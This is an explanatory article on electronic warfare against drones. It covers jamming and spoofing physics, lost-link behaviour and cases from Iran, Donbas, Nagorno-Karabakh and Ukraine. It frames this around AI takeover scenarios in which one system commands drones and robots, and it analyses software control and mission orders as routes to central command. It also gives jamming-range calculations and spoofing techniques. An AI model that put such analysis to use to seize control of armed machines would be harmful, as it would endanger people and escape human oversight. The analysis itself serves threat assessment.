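# Electronic warfare and centralized AI control of drones, robots and armed forces

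## The question, and how a radio link to a machine is jammed

In electronic warfare, armed forces detect, block and fake each other's radio signals and protect their own. Armies have done this for over a century, but drones have made it far more important because most of them depend on radio for nearly everything they do. A small attack drone in Ukraine typically receives steering commands and sends back live video by radio, and it finds its position from satellite signals. An enemy who disrupts any of these signals can often stop the drone without firing a shot.

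This dependence matters for AI takeover scenarios, which are accounts of how an AI system, or a person using one, might seize power. In some of them, a single system in a data centre commands huge numbers of drones and robots. Could it command them at all if an enemy can jam commands sent from a distance?

Jamming has stopped some drones in the war in Ukraine but not others. In UNITED24 Media's *Why Ukraine's Electronic Warfare Defenses Can't Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones*, the adviser Serhii Beskrestnov says two jamming zones over Kyiv block Shahed long-range attack drones that rely on satellite navigation or radio control, but Shaheds that guide themselves still hit the city. *Drone Wars Endgame*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that jamming will eventually fail. Even if that is right, it doesn't settle the question about the data centre. Nobody far away is steering a drone that no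 longer needs its radio, and whether anyone still commands it depends on what "command" means.

### Live piloting, mission orders and software control

Live piloting is second-by-second control from a distance. The pilot of an FPV drone (a small drone flown using live video from its own camera) watches the picture and moves the sticks, so the link has to work in both directions the whole time. An AI model piloting the drone from a data centre would need the same link. Most military drones still fly this way. Paul Scharre, of the Center for a New American Security, described current drones as largely remote controlled in an October 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, though he thought competition might push militaries to hand control to the machines.

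Mission orders are instructions on what to do and where. A commander sends them occasionally, and the machine carries them out by itself. Cruise missiles are an old example. According to the U.S. Space Force's *Milstar Satellite Communications System* (2020), a fact sheet on a family of protected military satellites, terminals at sea can load data in real time onto cruise missiles aboard submarines and destroyers. Nobody then has to fly the missile by hand. The link can fail between orders without harming the mission.

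Software control is the power to choose a machine's software, AI model, updates and access keys. Whoever has it can use it in a workshop weeks before the machine flies, and needs no link to the machine during the flight.

A force can be decentralized in one of these respects and centralized in another, as Russia's use of Chinese consumer drones shows. A volunteer group wrote replacement firmware (the software built into a device) called "1001" for drones made by DJI. It removed the manufacturer's flight limits and made the drones harder to mislead with false satellite signals. The group did not publish the firmware. According to The Record's *Cyberattack deals blow to Russian firmware used to repurpose civilian drones*, service centres installed it from special laptops that took their updates from a remote server. By March 2025 the developers claimed about 200,000 converted drones. Each drone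 had its own pilot, so live piloting was almost completely decentralized, but one small group chose the software for the whole fleet.

In July 2025 unknown hackers broke into the servers, put false messages on the laptops' screens and shut the system down. Jamming at the front could not have reached the servers. Shakirov, in *Hackers Disrupt Russia's Drone Weaponization Network*, counts more than 400 service centres in the network by August 2024 and estimates that the shutdown could hold up 500 to 560 conversions a day. These numbers rest on the developers' claims, which at least one analyst has called unverifiable. The attackers did not replace the firmware or seize any drones, so the case is evidence of a shared point of failure but only suggests what a hostile update might have done.

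Conversely, one headquarters could fly every drone in an army while a dozen manufacturers each controlled the software of their own models. Jamming would cripple the headquarters' control of the drones but would not affect the manufacturers' control of the software.

### Why the jammer aims at the receiver

Jamming means transmitting noise or interfering signals so that a receiver cannot recover the signal it needs. The receiver picks up the strong jamming signal along with the faint wanted one, and its electronics have to separate them. The transmitter sending the wanted signal keeps working normally.

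Anyone who wants to jam a drone therefore has to know where the receivers are. In InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект та "автопілот"* (2026), a Ukrainian-language article on how drones get round jamming, Maksym Teftul of the drone manufacturer TAF Industries explains that the drone carries receivers for the pilot's commands and for satellite navigation, while the pilot's equipment contains one for the video. Different jammers therefore target different links. The pilot needs both commands and video, so Teftul counts the drone as neutralized when either fails. The jammers he describes put out 50 watts or more, far above the power of the radios they work against.

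In *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained* (Laichter and Moroziuk, 2026), an officer with the call sign "Secret", whose unit in Ukraine's 112th Territorial Defense Brigade runs jammers near the Belarusian border, compares a drone's signal to a song from a loudspeaker. A bigger loudspeaker can drown it out, but a listener might still pick out the words. Playing a second rapper at the same speed works better. Likewise, radio interference that resembles the wanted signal is harder to filter out than plain noise. A jammer can also distribute its power in different ways. *Agent-Based Anti-Jamming Techniques for UAV Communications in Adversarial Environments* (Yang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes broadband jamming, which covers a wide range of frequencies at once, from narrowband jamming, which concentrates on a few critical ones, and from sweeping across the likely range.

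Spoofing, unlike jamming, means transmitting false signals that the receiver accepts as real. The usual target is satellite navigation. Civilian GPS signals are unencrypted and carry no proof of origin, according to *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms* (2026). A receiver will therefore lock on to a stronger counterfeit signal, and the attacker can then shift the position the receiver calculates. InternetUA reports that Ukrainian systems feed Shahed drones false coordinates and altitudes in this way, sending them off course until they run out of fuel.

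Spoofing can also break command links. For a time, Secret's unit imitated the Russian operator and sent drones a command to reconnect. The drones dropped their real controller, failed to find a new one and fell to the ground. For now, taking over an enemy's drone is much harder than denying the enemy its use. Thomas Withington, an electronic warfare analyst at the think tank RUSI, tells Forces News' *New electronic warfare arms race to hijack enemy drones* that a hijacker must obtain the system's code, understand it and then make the machine do what the hijacker wants, and that a software patch can undo the work. He expects AI to speed up the code-breaking.

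### What the machine does when the link fails

When jamming cuts a drone's radio link, the drone does whatever its programmers chose for that situation. Engineers call this its lost-link behaviour.

*Safety (Failsafe) Configuration*, in the manual of the widely used open-source autopilot PX4, describes a wide choice of responses to losing the pilot's signal. They include holding position, returning home, landing, stopping the motors at once, and ending the flight, for instance with a parachute. The timing is adjustable. Until a first timeout expires, the aircraft keeps flying on the last stick position it received. It then normally holds, in case the pilot reconnects, before it takes the chosen action. Owners can also switch the response off for particular flight modes, so that an aircraft on a pre-planned mission continues without the pilot's signal.

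A drone that loses its command link can return home only if it has a valid position on the map. Without one, PX4 tries to land using whatever local estimate of movement it has, and if it has none, it just descends. Jamming both the command link and satellite navigation therefore stops the drone from returning home and leaves it only these cruder ways of coming down.

When some Russian drones lose their link, they turn back towards the last place where they had a stable signal. Secret's unit exploits this by switching its jammer on, so that the drone turns back, and then off, so that it regains its signal and comes forward again. By repeating this, the soldiers keep the drone circling in one place until it runs out of fuel. Laichter and Moroziuk note that other drones fly on when jammed, and the same switching would achieve nothing against those. InternetUA describes a Ukrainian "cruise control"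 that also keeps a drone flying, holding course and height until contact returns. It is partly a protection against Ukraine's own jammers, which also bring down many Ukrainian drones.

So a lost-link rule is a kind of order given in advance, and whoever has software control writes it.

### The jamming-to-signal ratio

How close does a jammer have to be? In free space, with nothing in the way, the answer takes a few lines.

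Radio power spreads out over a sphere, so at distance $R$ a transmitter of power $P$ and antenna gain $G$ (a measure of how well the antenna concentrates power in one direction) delivers $PG/4\pi R^2$ watts per square metre. A receiving antenna with effective area $A$ collects that amount times $A$. Write the wanted signal from the operator as $S$ and the jamming as $J$:

$$S = \frac{P_{o}\,G\,A}{4\pi R_{o}^2}, \qquad J = \frac{P_{j}\,G\,A}{4\pi R_{j}^2}$$

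Assume that the operator and the jammer have equally good antennas, that the drone's antenna receives equally well from both directions, and that all the jammer's power falls on the frequencies in use. Then almost everything cancels:

$$\frac{J}{S} = \frac{P_{j}}{P_{o}} \times \left(\frac{R_{o}}{R_{j}}\right)^2$$

This is the jamming-to-signal ratio. *Electronic Warfare*, a set of U.S. Air Force Academy course slides, inverts the formula to signal over jamming and keeps the antenna gains in it.

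If an operator's 1-watt transmitter is 10 km from the drone and a 50-watt jammer is 2 km from it, the power ratio is 50 and the distance ratio is 5, which squares to 25. The jamming therefore arrives 50 × 25 = 1,250 times as strong as the command. Engineers write such ratios in decibels (dB), ten times the base-ten logarithm, so 10 dB is a factor of 10, 20 dB a factor of 100 and 30 dB a factor of 1,000. A ratio of 1,250 is about 31 dB.

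Suppose the receiver still works when the jamming is ten times as strong as the signal, a tolerance of 10 dB. This is similar to textbook cases. In the Air Force Academy's exercise, a radio-guided missile works until the signal falls to 0.06 times the jamming, a tolerance of about 12 dB. With the drone 10 km from its operator, setting $J/S$ to 10 and solving for the jammer's distance gives roughly 22 km, so a jammer any closer to the receiver breaks the link.

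The operator could transmit with more power, but it would take 125 watts to bring the ratio at 2 km back down to 10 dB. It is better to use an antenna that rejects the jamming. A drone with several antenna elements can combine what they receive so that signals from one direction cancel out. *Anti-Jamming based on Null-Steering Antennas and Intelligent UAV Swarm Behavior* (2025) simulates a group of four drones with such antennas. If the antenna suppresses the jamming by a further 30 dB, the receiver's total tolerance rises to 40 dB and the 22 km shrinks to about 0.7 km. In practice, the gain depends on how many directions the jamming comes from, since each extra jammer on a new bearing needs its own cancellation.

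If a drone flies straight at a target 12 km from its operator, and the jammer is at the target, the command signal weakens along the way as the jamming grows. With a tolerance of 10 dB, the link fails 3.7 km from the operator, more than 8 km short of the target. With the better antenna, it lasts until about 800 metres from the jammer. The pilot most needs to steer in that last stretch, so designers have tried to cover it with drones that trail a fibre-optic cable and with terminal guidance, which is software that steers the final approach to a target already chosen. Cables are now common. Vivdych (2026) reports in *20% to 70%* that 70% of the drones Ukraine's National Guard uses have them.

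### Terrain and the horizon

The free-space formula can overstate the range of both the link and the jammer because it ignores the horizon. *Jamming Efficacy of Communications Links* (Warrington, 2022) starts from the rule that two antennas need a clear radio path between them, whether to communicate or to jam, and that height extends the range. Over smooth ground, the radio horizon in kilometres is roughly 4.1 times the sum of the square roots of the two antenna heights in metres. A jammer on a 2-metre mast can reach a drone at 100 metres from about 47 km away. For a drone at 16 metres, the limit is about 22 km. Below that height, the drone starts to drop out of sight of a jammer that would be close enough according to the free-space formula.

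Hills, woods and buildings also block radio signals, though less predictably, and the effect depends heavily on which path they block. A ridge between the jammer and the drone protects the link, but one between the operator and the drone weakens the command signal and leaves the jamming at full strength. *Communication Channel Modelling of Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2026) treats the probability of a clear line of sight as a main influence on how much signal a drone link loses.

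Signals also fade faster near the ground, where the direct wave and its reflection partly cancel. In Warrington's model, received power there falls with the fourth power of distance instead of the square, so the ratio of jamming to signal becomes $(P_j/P_o)(R_o/R_j)^4$ for antennas of equal height. In the running example, this raises the ratio for a jammer 2 km away from 31 dB to 45 dB, but shrinks the radius within which it breaks the link of a receiver that tolerates 10 dB from 22 km to 15 km. A jammer therefore affects low-lying machines such as ground robots more strongly at close range, but over a shorter distance. Warrington also calculates how close two radios must be for the signal to match the jamming. In one of Warrington's examples, they must be within 1.9 km of each other when the jammer is 3 km from the receiver, 2.5 km when it is 4 km away, and 3.1 km when it is 5 km away. Warrington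 notes that these estimates assume a flat earth with no land cover.

The horizon makes the video link harder to jam because the receiver is with the pilot, usually on or near the ground. The line of sight between two 2-metre masts extends only about 12 km. A jammer beside the drone's target may therefore have a clear line of sight to the approaching drone but none to the pilot's antenna. It can still defeat the drone by jamming the commands sent to it.

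### Why a short order gets through

How hard a message is to jam also depends heavily on how much information it contains, and this is what separates live piloting from mission orders.

The technique is called spread spectrum. The sender multiplies each bit of the message by a fast, random-looking sequence of pluses and minuses, which smears the signal over a much wider band of frequencies than it needs. The receiver holds the same sequence and multiplies again. For the wanted signal the two multiplications undo each other and the original bit reappears, narrow and strong. The jamming has only been multiplied once, so it comes out smeared, and a narrow filter removes most of it. Pickholtz, Schilling and Milstein (1982), in *Theory of Spread-Spectrum Communications*, define the resulting advantage, the processing gain, as the width of the band divided by the width the data would need alone.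 For simple signals that is close to

$$G_p = \frac{\text{bandwidth in hertz}}{\text{data rate in bits per second}}$$

In their example, the jammer puts nine times as much energy into each bit as the sender does. When each bit is sent as 200 pluses and minuses, a gain of 23 dB, only one or two bits in a million come out wrong.

Over a 20 MHz band, live video sent at 5 million bits per second has a processing gain of 4, or 6 dB, while an order sent at 100 bits per second has a gain of 200,000, or 53 dB.

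Only part of the gain is usable. Pickholtz and colleagues subtract the signal quality that the receiver needs after despreading and the losses in the equipment, and call the remainder the jamming margin. The table assumes an illustrative 10 dB for the two together and again uses the 1-watt operator 10 km away and the 50-watt jammer in free space. The two middle rows use data rates from *Potential Data Link Candidates for Civilian Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2019), a survey of drone radio links.

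| Message | Data rate | Processing gain | Highest J/S at which it gets through | Jammer breaks the link within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live video | 5 Mbit/s | 6 dB | −4 dB | 112 km |
| Telemetry and modest video | 1 Mbit/s | 13 dB | 3 dB | 50 km |
| Basic command-and-control data | 3 kbit/s | 38 dB | 28 dB | 2.7 km |
| Short order | 100 bit/s | 53 dB | 43 dB | 0.5 km |

Jamming stops live piloting long before it stops a short order. With the jammer 2 km away, the ratio is 31 dB. At that level the video is unusable, but the short order gets through with 12 dB to spare. The table leaves out the horizon, which would shorten the larger distances. It also uses the same geometry for every row so that only the message changes, although real video travels the other way, to the pilot. Neither simplification changes the comparison much.

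A hundred bits per second is enough to send an order. About 50 bits can mark any point on Earth to the nearest metre. Another 128 bits provide cryptographic proof that the order is genuine, to guard against spoofing, and a few more specify what to do there. Sending all of this takes about two seconds, while one second of the video would take almost 14 hours at the same rate. An order can also be delayed, so the sender can repeat it all day, and a jammer has to block every attempt to stop it.

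Armed forces already use links this slow. The U.S. Space Force's *Advanced Extremely High Frequency System (AEHF)* lists data rates from 75 bits per second to about 8 million for the satellites that followed Milstar. The same trade between data rate and resistance to jamming applies to satellite communication generally. *Low Earth Orbit Satellite Security and Reliability* (2022) describes lengthening the spreading sequence when jamming is strong and accepting a lower data rate.

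Processing gain depends on the sequence staying secret, because an enemy who obtains the keys can send jamming that the receiver will not spread out. Sender and receiver must also stay precisely in step, which gets harder with very long sequences. A jammer that is close enough can overload the receiver's first amplifier before the receiver despreads the signal. Pickholtz and colleagues warn that when a radio hops among 100 frequencies, a jammer on just one of them can still spoil about one bit in a hundred, despite a nominal gain of 20 dB. That is too many errors unless the message carries extra bits for correcting them.

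Satellite navigation is easy to jam, despite its high processing gain, because its signal is so weak when it reaches the ground. The signal is spread-spectrum with a very low data rate, and *Proliferation of GPS/GNSS Jammer Devices*, a slide set from the United Nations Office for Outer Space Affairs, gives the civilian version a processing gain of 20,000, or 43 dB. But each satellite's 50-watt transmitter covers more than a third of the Earth, and the guaranteed power at the ground is only about 10⁻¹⁶ watts. By the free-space formula, the signal from a 1-watt jammer 10 km away with a clear path arrives about 16,000 times stronger, or 42 dB, which cancels almost all of that gain. This is why even a modest jammer on the ground can deny satellite positioning over a wide area, as *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (2026) notes. A drone may therefore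 receive an order to go to a certain point on the map when it can no longer determine its own position.

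## Before 2022: remotely piloted aircraft and the older problem of lost contact

In the 2000s the United States fought opponents who could rarely jam signals. Its best-known drones, the Predator and the Reaper, needed a continuous satellite link to crews on another continent. This experience made central control of distant machines look natural, although other weapons had long worked without it.

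### Flying from another continent

The US Air Force flew remotely piloted aircraft using a method it called remote split operations. A crew near the war zone launched the aircraft over a direct radio link and then handed it to a crew in the United States, who flew the mission by satellite. The local crew took over again for the landing. *A Division of Labor*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, puts the handover about 25 miles from the base.

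The local crew was needed because of signal delay. Communications satellites of this kind orbit about 36,000 km up, so a command travels at least 72,000 km, which takes a quarter of a second. The picture showing its effect takes as long to come back, and video processing and ground relays add more delay. SatNews (2009) gives the total as two seconds, while a Predator squadron commander in *A Division of Labor* puts it at six. Either is too long for landing by hand, because an aircraft approaching at 40 metres per second covers 80 metres in two seconds and 240 metres in six.

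Creech Air Force Base's *SLR* describes the Reaper's later move to automatic take-off and landing, which reduces the need for pilots on site. This added onboard autonomy extended what a distant crew could do.

The satellite link also had to carry video. Baghal (2016), in *SATCOM Supply Versus Demand and the Impact on Remotely Piloted Aircraft ISR*, cites a 2010 Air Force plan to increase daily patrols from 45 to 65. The data rate they required would rise by 600%, largely because of better sensors. Military satellites lacked the capacity, so the Air Force leased commercial ones, which had no protection against jamming. Baghal counts 50 documented cases of interference with satellites the US military used during 16 months of the Iraq war, though some may have been accidental.

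In 2010, most of the US military's unmanned aircraft were piloted remotely but not centrally. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2012), the fleet grew from 167 aircraft in 2002 to nearly 7,500 in 2010, helped by growing satellite bandwidth. Only 215 of these were Predators and Reapers, while more than 5,300 were Ravens, small hand-launched drones that soldiers flew from nearby.

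The Air Force knew that the satellite links were vulnerable. Carr (2011), in *U.S. Air Force Study Reports Vulnerabilities in Drone C2 Systems*, reports that the service's scientific advisers warned that equipment for jamming commercial satellite links was widely available and could deny command and control. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *End of 65 Caps* (2013), General Mike Hostage calls both aircraft "useless" against modern defences, though his reason was that an enemy would quickly shoot them down. The journalist Kelsey Atherton, writing in 2018, called remotely piloted vehicles "an anomaly of open skies" because they needed airspace free of enemy aircraft and interference-free radio spectrum.

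### The drone that Iran captured

In late 2011 an American RQ-170, a stealth surveillance drone, came down in Iran largely intact. ISAF (2011), the NATO-led force in Afghanistan, said only that the operators of a missing drone had "lost control of the aircraft". *Obama demands Iran return downed US drone* (The Express Tribune, 2011) reports that President Obama confirmed Iran had it. The cause of the loss is still disputed.

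An unnamed Iranian engineer said in The Christian Science Monitor's *Iran hijacked US drone, says Iranian engineer* that Iranian specialists jammed the drone's communication links, which put it on autopilot, and then spoofed its satellite navigation so that it landed in Iran as if at its base in Afghanistan. The engineer said the drone's underside was damaged because the two sites differed in altitude by a few metres. A senior US military official told ABC News in *U.S. Continues Radio Silence on Drone Held by Iran* (2011) that there was no indication of jamming or a cyberattack, and that the military regarded the loss as a malfunction.

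Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys (2012), in *Drone Hack*, call the Iranian claims "highly questionable", because the drone should have been using encrypted military signals that are extremely hard to fake. But they note that it might have been programmed to fall back on civilian signals when the military ones were jammed. In June 2012 they showed that false civilian signals, sent from 620 metres away, could push a hovering civilian drone off its position, with a safety pilot standing by throughout. They write that making a drone crash this way is fairly easy, but landing it gently requires fine control, which is hard to achieve.

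The Iranian explanation depends heavily on what the RQ-170 was programmed to do when it lost contact, and published accounts disagree about this. The Aviationist's *Captured U.S. stealthy drone was hijacked exploiting GPS vulnerability* (2011) says that the aircraft was meant to circle until contact returned or the fuel ran out. If so, spoofing its position would not have made it land. An analyst in The Christian Science Monitor's *US considered missions to destroy RQ-170 Sentinel drone lost in Iran* says that it was programmed to return to base, and infers from its failure to do so that something broke. That inference is weak, because a successfully spoofed drone would also have failed to return. A malfunction remains the simpler explanation, but the public evidence does not rule out the Iranian one.

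### Monitoring drones in Donbas

The evidence from eastern Ukraine is much better because the drones' operators published what happened to them. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) used drones to monitor the fighting there from October 2014. OSCE (2014) reported that on 3 November one of them encountered "military-grade GPS jamming" twice in twenty minutes over Chermalyk, a village under separatist control. The drone left the area and landed safely. A Ukrainian liaison officer denied that Ukrainian forces were responsible for the jamming.

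Some later drones were lost. *OSCE drone downed after it spotted Russian military movement by night* (Coynash, 2018) describes one that disappeared in October 2018, soon after jamming began, while it was watching a convoy and an air-defence missile system in territory outside government control. By early 2021 interference was routine. OSCE's *Spot Report 6/2021* (2021) says that 62.5% of long-range flights over two months encountered it, most of them more than once. On 6 April, for the first time, interference prevented a long-range drone from taking off. In June another long-range drone was lost near the same base after jamming disrupted both its satellite receivers during landing (OSCE, 2021).

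These reports mostly concern satellite navigation, so they provide little evidence of how well the command links would have withstood interference. They also show how hard it can be to identify who was responsible. The base was about 25 km from the front line, and the OSCE could locate the source of the interference only to within a radius of tens of kilometres, an area that includes territory on both sides.

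### Nagorno-Karabakh, 2020

In autumn 2020 Azerbaijan defeated Armenia in a 44-day war over the Nagorno-Karabakh region, with much help from the Bayraktar TB2, a Turkish armed drone flown by remote control. ECFR's *Military lessons from Nagorno-Karabakh* (2020), a commentary from a European think tank, attributes the drones' success to Armenia's lack of a jammer able to cut the link between them and their control stations. Some observers drew the more general conclusion that such drones now dominated the battlefield.

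That may be slightly too strong. In *Bayraktars Over Artsakh* (Nazaretyan, 2021), Armenia's former chief of staff claims that the Russian-made Polye-21 system disrupted the drones for four days before Azerbaijan adapted. Polye-21 is designed to jam satellite navigation, so both accounts could be true.

Claims that jamming brought the drones down in large numbers are harder to believe. bne IntelliNews' *Russia knocked Turkish drones out of sky in Armenia claims report* (2020) repeats a report that a Russian Krasukha jammer downed nine TB2s near the Russian base at Gyumri. Nine losses would have been most of Azerbaijan's TB2 fleet, which estimates collected by Nazaretyan put at six to ten or somewhat more. The military blog Oryx found visual evidence of only two TB2 losses in the entire war, though some wrecks may never have been photographed.

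So the war provides little evidence of how remotely piloted drones fare against serious jamming. Azerbaijan also had the Israeli Harop, which circles over an area before diving onto a target and was less vulnerable to jamming because it needed no guidance link. ECFR says it kept working in adverse conditions, though less effectively.

### Weapons that never needed the link

The Harop descends from the Harpy, which Israel developed in the 1980s to attack air-defence radars. A crew launches the Harpy towards an area likely to contain such radars. The weapon circles for up to a few hours, searching for radar signals that match types stored in its memory, and dives at the source when it detects one. No human chooses the individual radar. The enemy can protect a radar by switching it off, but that leaves the sky undefended while the radar is off.

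Cruise missiles had the different problem of navigating long distances before satellite navigation existed. An inertial system calculates a missile's position from its accelerations, but small errors build up over time. From the late 1970s, American designers corrected these errors with terrain matching. The missile measures its height above the ground with a radar altimeter and subtracts this from its altitude above sea level to get the elevation of the ground. Repeated measurements along the flight path form a profile of the terrain. The computer finds where this profile best fits a stored map and corrects the missile's position.

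The method fails over water or flat desert, where every height profile looks alike. Someone must also map the route beforehand, so the missile depends on whoever supplies the maps, even though it needs no signal in flight. Modern visual navigation, which uses camera images instead of height profiles, has the same dependence.

CODE ("Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment"), a programme of the US military research agency DARPA, aimed to develop software that would let a group of drones work together where interference made remote piloting impossible. A human commander would supervise the group instead of flying the drones, using a link that carried very little data. Paul Scharre told Atherton that the developers had to plan for at most 50 kilobits per second back to the commander, enough for a low-resolution snapshot every other second. That is a hundredth of the rate assumed earlier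 for live video, and the reduction adds another 20 dB of processing gain over the same band.

### Submarine orders and coded locks

Nuclear forces have long faced the problem of lost contact, with more at stake than other forces. Missile submarines stay underwater to avoid detection, but seawater absorbs radio waves, especially at high frequencies. Very-low-frequency signals (3 to 30 kilohertz) can reach an antenna 10 to 20 metres down, but they carry at most a few hundred bits per second. From 1989 to 2004, the US Navy also ran a 76-hertz transmitter whose signals reached much deeper. Sending a three-letter code took about 15 minutes, so the Navy used it mainly to call submarines up to a depth where they could receive longer messages. Submarines normally listen without replying, because a transmission could reveal their position.

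A link this slow is still enough to order a nuclear attack. The crew, the missiles and the target plans are already on board, so the order only has to specify a plan and carry proof that it is genuine. This is the most extreme form of mission orders and the clearest evidence that a central authority can command very destructive forces over a very poor link.

A central command can also decide in advance what its forces should do if they lose contact, as operators do when they set a drone's lost-link behaviour. Each British prime minister handwrites letters to the commanders of the country's missile submarines, to be opened if an attack has destroyed the government.

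Coded locks, known as permissive action links, keep a nuclear weapon from arming without the right code. The United States began fitting them in the early 1960s, first to weapons stationed in Europe, where a local officer or an allied army might otherwise have been able to use them. The president could then disperse weapons among many bases and still withhold the authority to use them, without sending any message. The centre has to get a message through only when it wants to release a weapon, so an enemy who jams that message keeps the weapon locked.

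A lock of this kind lets the centre block a weapon's use, but not steer the weapon or make its crew obey. The United States left its submarine missiles without such locks throughout the Cold War because a crew that had lost contact with Washington could not have received the code, and an enemy might have disarmed the submarines by destroying the government. The navy relied instead on procedures that required several people to cooperate. The United States accepted weaker central control over the weapons most likely to be cut off so that they would still work.

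### Fighting on with the last orders

By 2021, some people had argued in detail that AI would nonetheless make command more centralized again. They reasoned that humans could not pilot 10,000 small drones against a capable enemy. The video alone would require 50 billion bits per second, at 5 million per drone. The drones would have to fly themselves, and only a computer could coordinate so many. They admitted that such an army would have a new weakness, since one break-in or unexpected fault at the centre might disable all of it.

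Their remedy was to run the same command software on many vehicles. Given the same observations, every copy would issue the same orders, so destroying one vehicle would not disrupt command. If the links failed, each vehicle or small group would keep fighting under its last orders until it could rejoin the others.

The weak point is the assumption of "the same observations". When jamming splits a network, its parts must either wait for one another or act on different information about the battle, and better software cannot remove that choice. Suppose two groups of machines each watch one mountain pass. Together they can beat the enemy's column, but separately they lose. While they can communicate, whichever group sees the column calls the other. Once the link is cut, a group that sees an empty pass cannot tell whether the column is at the other pass or still at its base. If it attacks the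 base while the column is at the other pass, its partner fights alone and loses. A standing order to go to the other pass would protect both groups, but they would miss the chance to attack together if the column was still at its base.

Identical machines bring other dangers. If they all share one encryption key, an enemy who extracts it from a captured vehicle can read all their messages. They also share their software's flaws, so they can all make the same mistake at once. An army can hardly plan for that, though it can plan for losing a tenth of its machines at random.

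These objections show that jamming would make such an army clumsier and easier to outmanoeuvre, but not that it would stop fighting. Cutting the link could make the army harder to stop. Hiroo Onoda, a Japanese lieutenant cut off on the Philippine island of Lubang, dismissed leaflets announcing the 1945 surrender as enemy fakes. He fought on until 1974, when his former commander travelled to the island and relieved him of duty.

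## 2022 to 2024: mass jamming in Ukraine and attempts to keep the pilot connected

Both armies in Ukraine jam heavily and depend on remotely piloted drones, so the war provides evidence that was missing from Nagorno-Karabakh. Designers put much of their work into keeping a human pilot connected, first with better radio links and then with cable, rather than going straight from radio control to autonomous weapons.

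### How jamming spread along the front

Russia relied at first on large electronic warfare systems. *Meatgrinder* (Watling and Reynolds, 2023), a study for the think tank RUSI based on interviews with Ukrainian soldiers, describes an extremely high density of them in Donbas in 2022. By spring 2023 Russia had about one major system for every 10 km of front, usually some 7 km behind it. At that spacing, the 1,200 km front would have needed about 120. Their crews mostly attacked drones, but could also block the receivers of Ukrainian tactical radios up to about 10 km beyond the front line. In the south, Russia was thought to have eight helicopters carrying jammers, which could reach farther than similar ground equipment because they were higher up.

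Small jammers came next, and in 2023 Ukrainian forces estimated that every platoon of Russian line infantry had at least one anti-drone system, usually including a directional jammer. Reuters reported in *Ukraine’s AI drones are now actively deployed in combat* (November 2024) that equipment once reserved for the most valuable targets had become common in trenches and on ordinary vehicles.

A jammer this small can work because the drone flies towards it. When an FPV drone is 100 metres from a truck and 10 km from its pilot, the signal from a 1-watt jammer on the truck reaches the drone 10,000 times as strong as a 1-watt command signal from the pilot.

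Jamming also protected the area behind the front. For three years neither side struck effectively there, which the Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Drone Innovations are Likely Achieving Effects of Battlefield Air Interdiction* (2025) attributes to dense air defences and electronic warfare. By August 2025, Russia had partly overcome this problem with new drones and tactics.

### What the loss and hit rates measure

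Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month in 2023, according to a widely quoted estimate that Watling and Reynolds obtained from interviews. The figure covers losses of all kinds, and they write only that Russian interference with satellite navigation contributed to them. They do not say how many flights Ukraine made, so the figure does not give a loss rate.

Confidential Ukrainian assessments, described by The Washington Post in May 2024, found that more than half of Ukraine's American-made, GPS-guided Excalibur shells hit their targets early in 2023. Within months the rate fell below 10%, and Ukraine stopped using them. These figures are based on direct visual observation, and according to the assessments, crews fired far fewer shells later in the period and many landed unobserved. Isegoria's *The peak efficiency of a new weapon system* (2024) quotes a steeper fall, from 70% to 6%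 in six weeks, which Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute reported to Congress.

According to the Ukrainian assessments, Excalibur shells missed because of GPS jamming, which is probably the main cause. But guided shells from other Western countries also became less effective, including some that do not steer by GPS, and nobody has publicly explained why. The slow calculations and programming required before each Excalibur shot help explain why crews stopped using it, but they do not explain the misses.

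Other weapons resisted jamming better. JDAM guided bombs surprised Russia in February 2023, but within weeks they were missing by 20 metres to more than a kilometre. The manufacturer supplied a more resistant version in May, Russia increased its jamming, and the hit rate reached its low in July, but it was above 60% for much of the year. Nearly 90% of GBU-39 small bombs hit their targets. Britain's Storm Shadow missile was less vulnerable because it also navigates by matching terrain, as American cruise missiles did in the 1970s.

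The best-known hit rates for FPV drones come from an unnamed Ukrainian official, who told Reuters in July 2024 that most units hit 30–50% of their targets, that new pilots could hit as few as 10%, and that jamming was the main problem. Reuters does not say how the hits were counted.

One pilot, Jajcay (2025), published his own count in *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck*, which describes his six months as a foreign volunteer with a Ukrainian drone team in Donbas. The last row of the table is the remainder after subtracting the categories he gives.

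| What happened to the flight | Share |
|---|---|
| The drone hit the intended target and exploded | 43% |
| Enemy jamming brought it down | 31% |
| It hit the target but did not explode | about 10% |
| Interference from another drone made it fail | at least 3% |
| Ukrainian jamming brought it down | about 3% |
| Other failures, such as flat batteries and crashes into trees | about 10% |

If the flights brought down by enemy jammers had instead hit their targets as often as the rest, the hit rate would have been 43/69, or about 62%. Jamming was the largest single cause of failure, but almost four flights in ten would have failed without it.

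The table also leaves out the drones, about a quarter, that a technical fault kept on the ground. The success rate drops to between 20 and 30% if it includes missions that the team turned down because of weather, faults or interference. Most flights were also against targets that another weapon had already hit. These figures come from one team in one of the most heavily contested sectors, but the 43% falls within the range that the official gave Reuters.

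Earlier FPV drones seem to have done worse. Zaloga, an analyst at the Teal Group, cites Ukrainian sources that put the first generation's hit rate at 10%, and he suspects it was lower. He points to poor construction, wind and flat batteries as well as jamming. These failures rarely appeared on social media. European Security & Defence's *Beyond the drone line* (2025) notes that FPV drones are unusually good at producing videos of their own strikes, which made easy propaganda.

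### New frequencies and frequency hopping

A jammer blocks only the frequencies it transmits on, so a pilot can escape it by switching to a frequency it does not cover. This takes a different radio and antenna on the drone and matching equipment on the ground. The enemy then has to discover the change and build or buy jammers for the new band.

If the enemy keeps jamming the old band as well, it has to divide its power. In the earlier free-space example, a 50-watt jammer could break a 10 km link from 22 km away. Spreading the same power evenly over ten times as many frequencies reduces that distance to 7 km and the jammed area to a tenth.

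The advantage seldom lasts. Patt told Congress that a new weapon system is most effective for only about two weeks before countermeasures appear. Useful frequencies are also limited, and the lower ones get past hills and trees more easily than the higher ones but need larger antennas and have less room for video.

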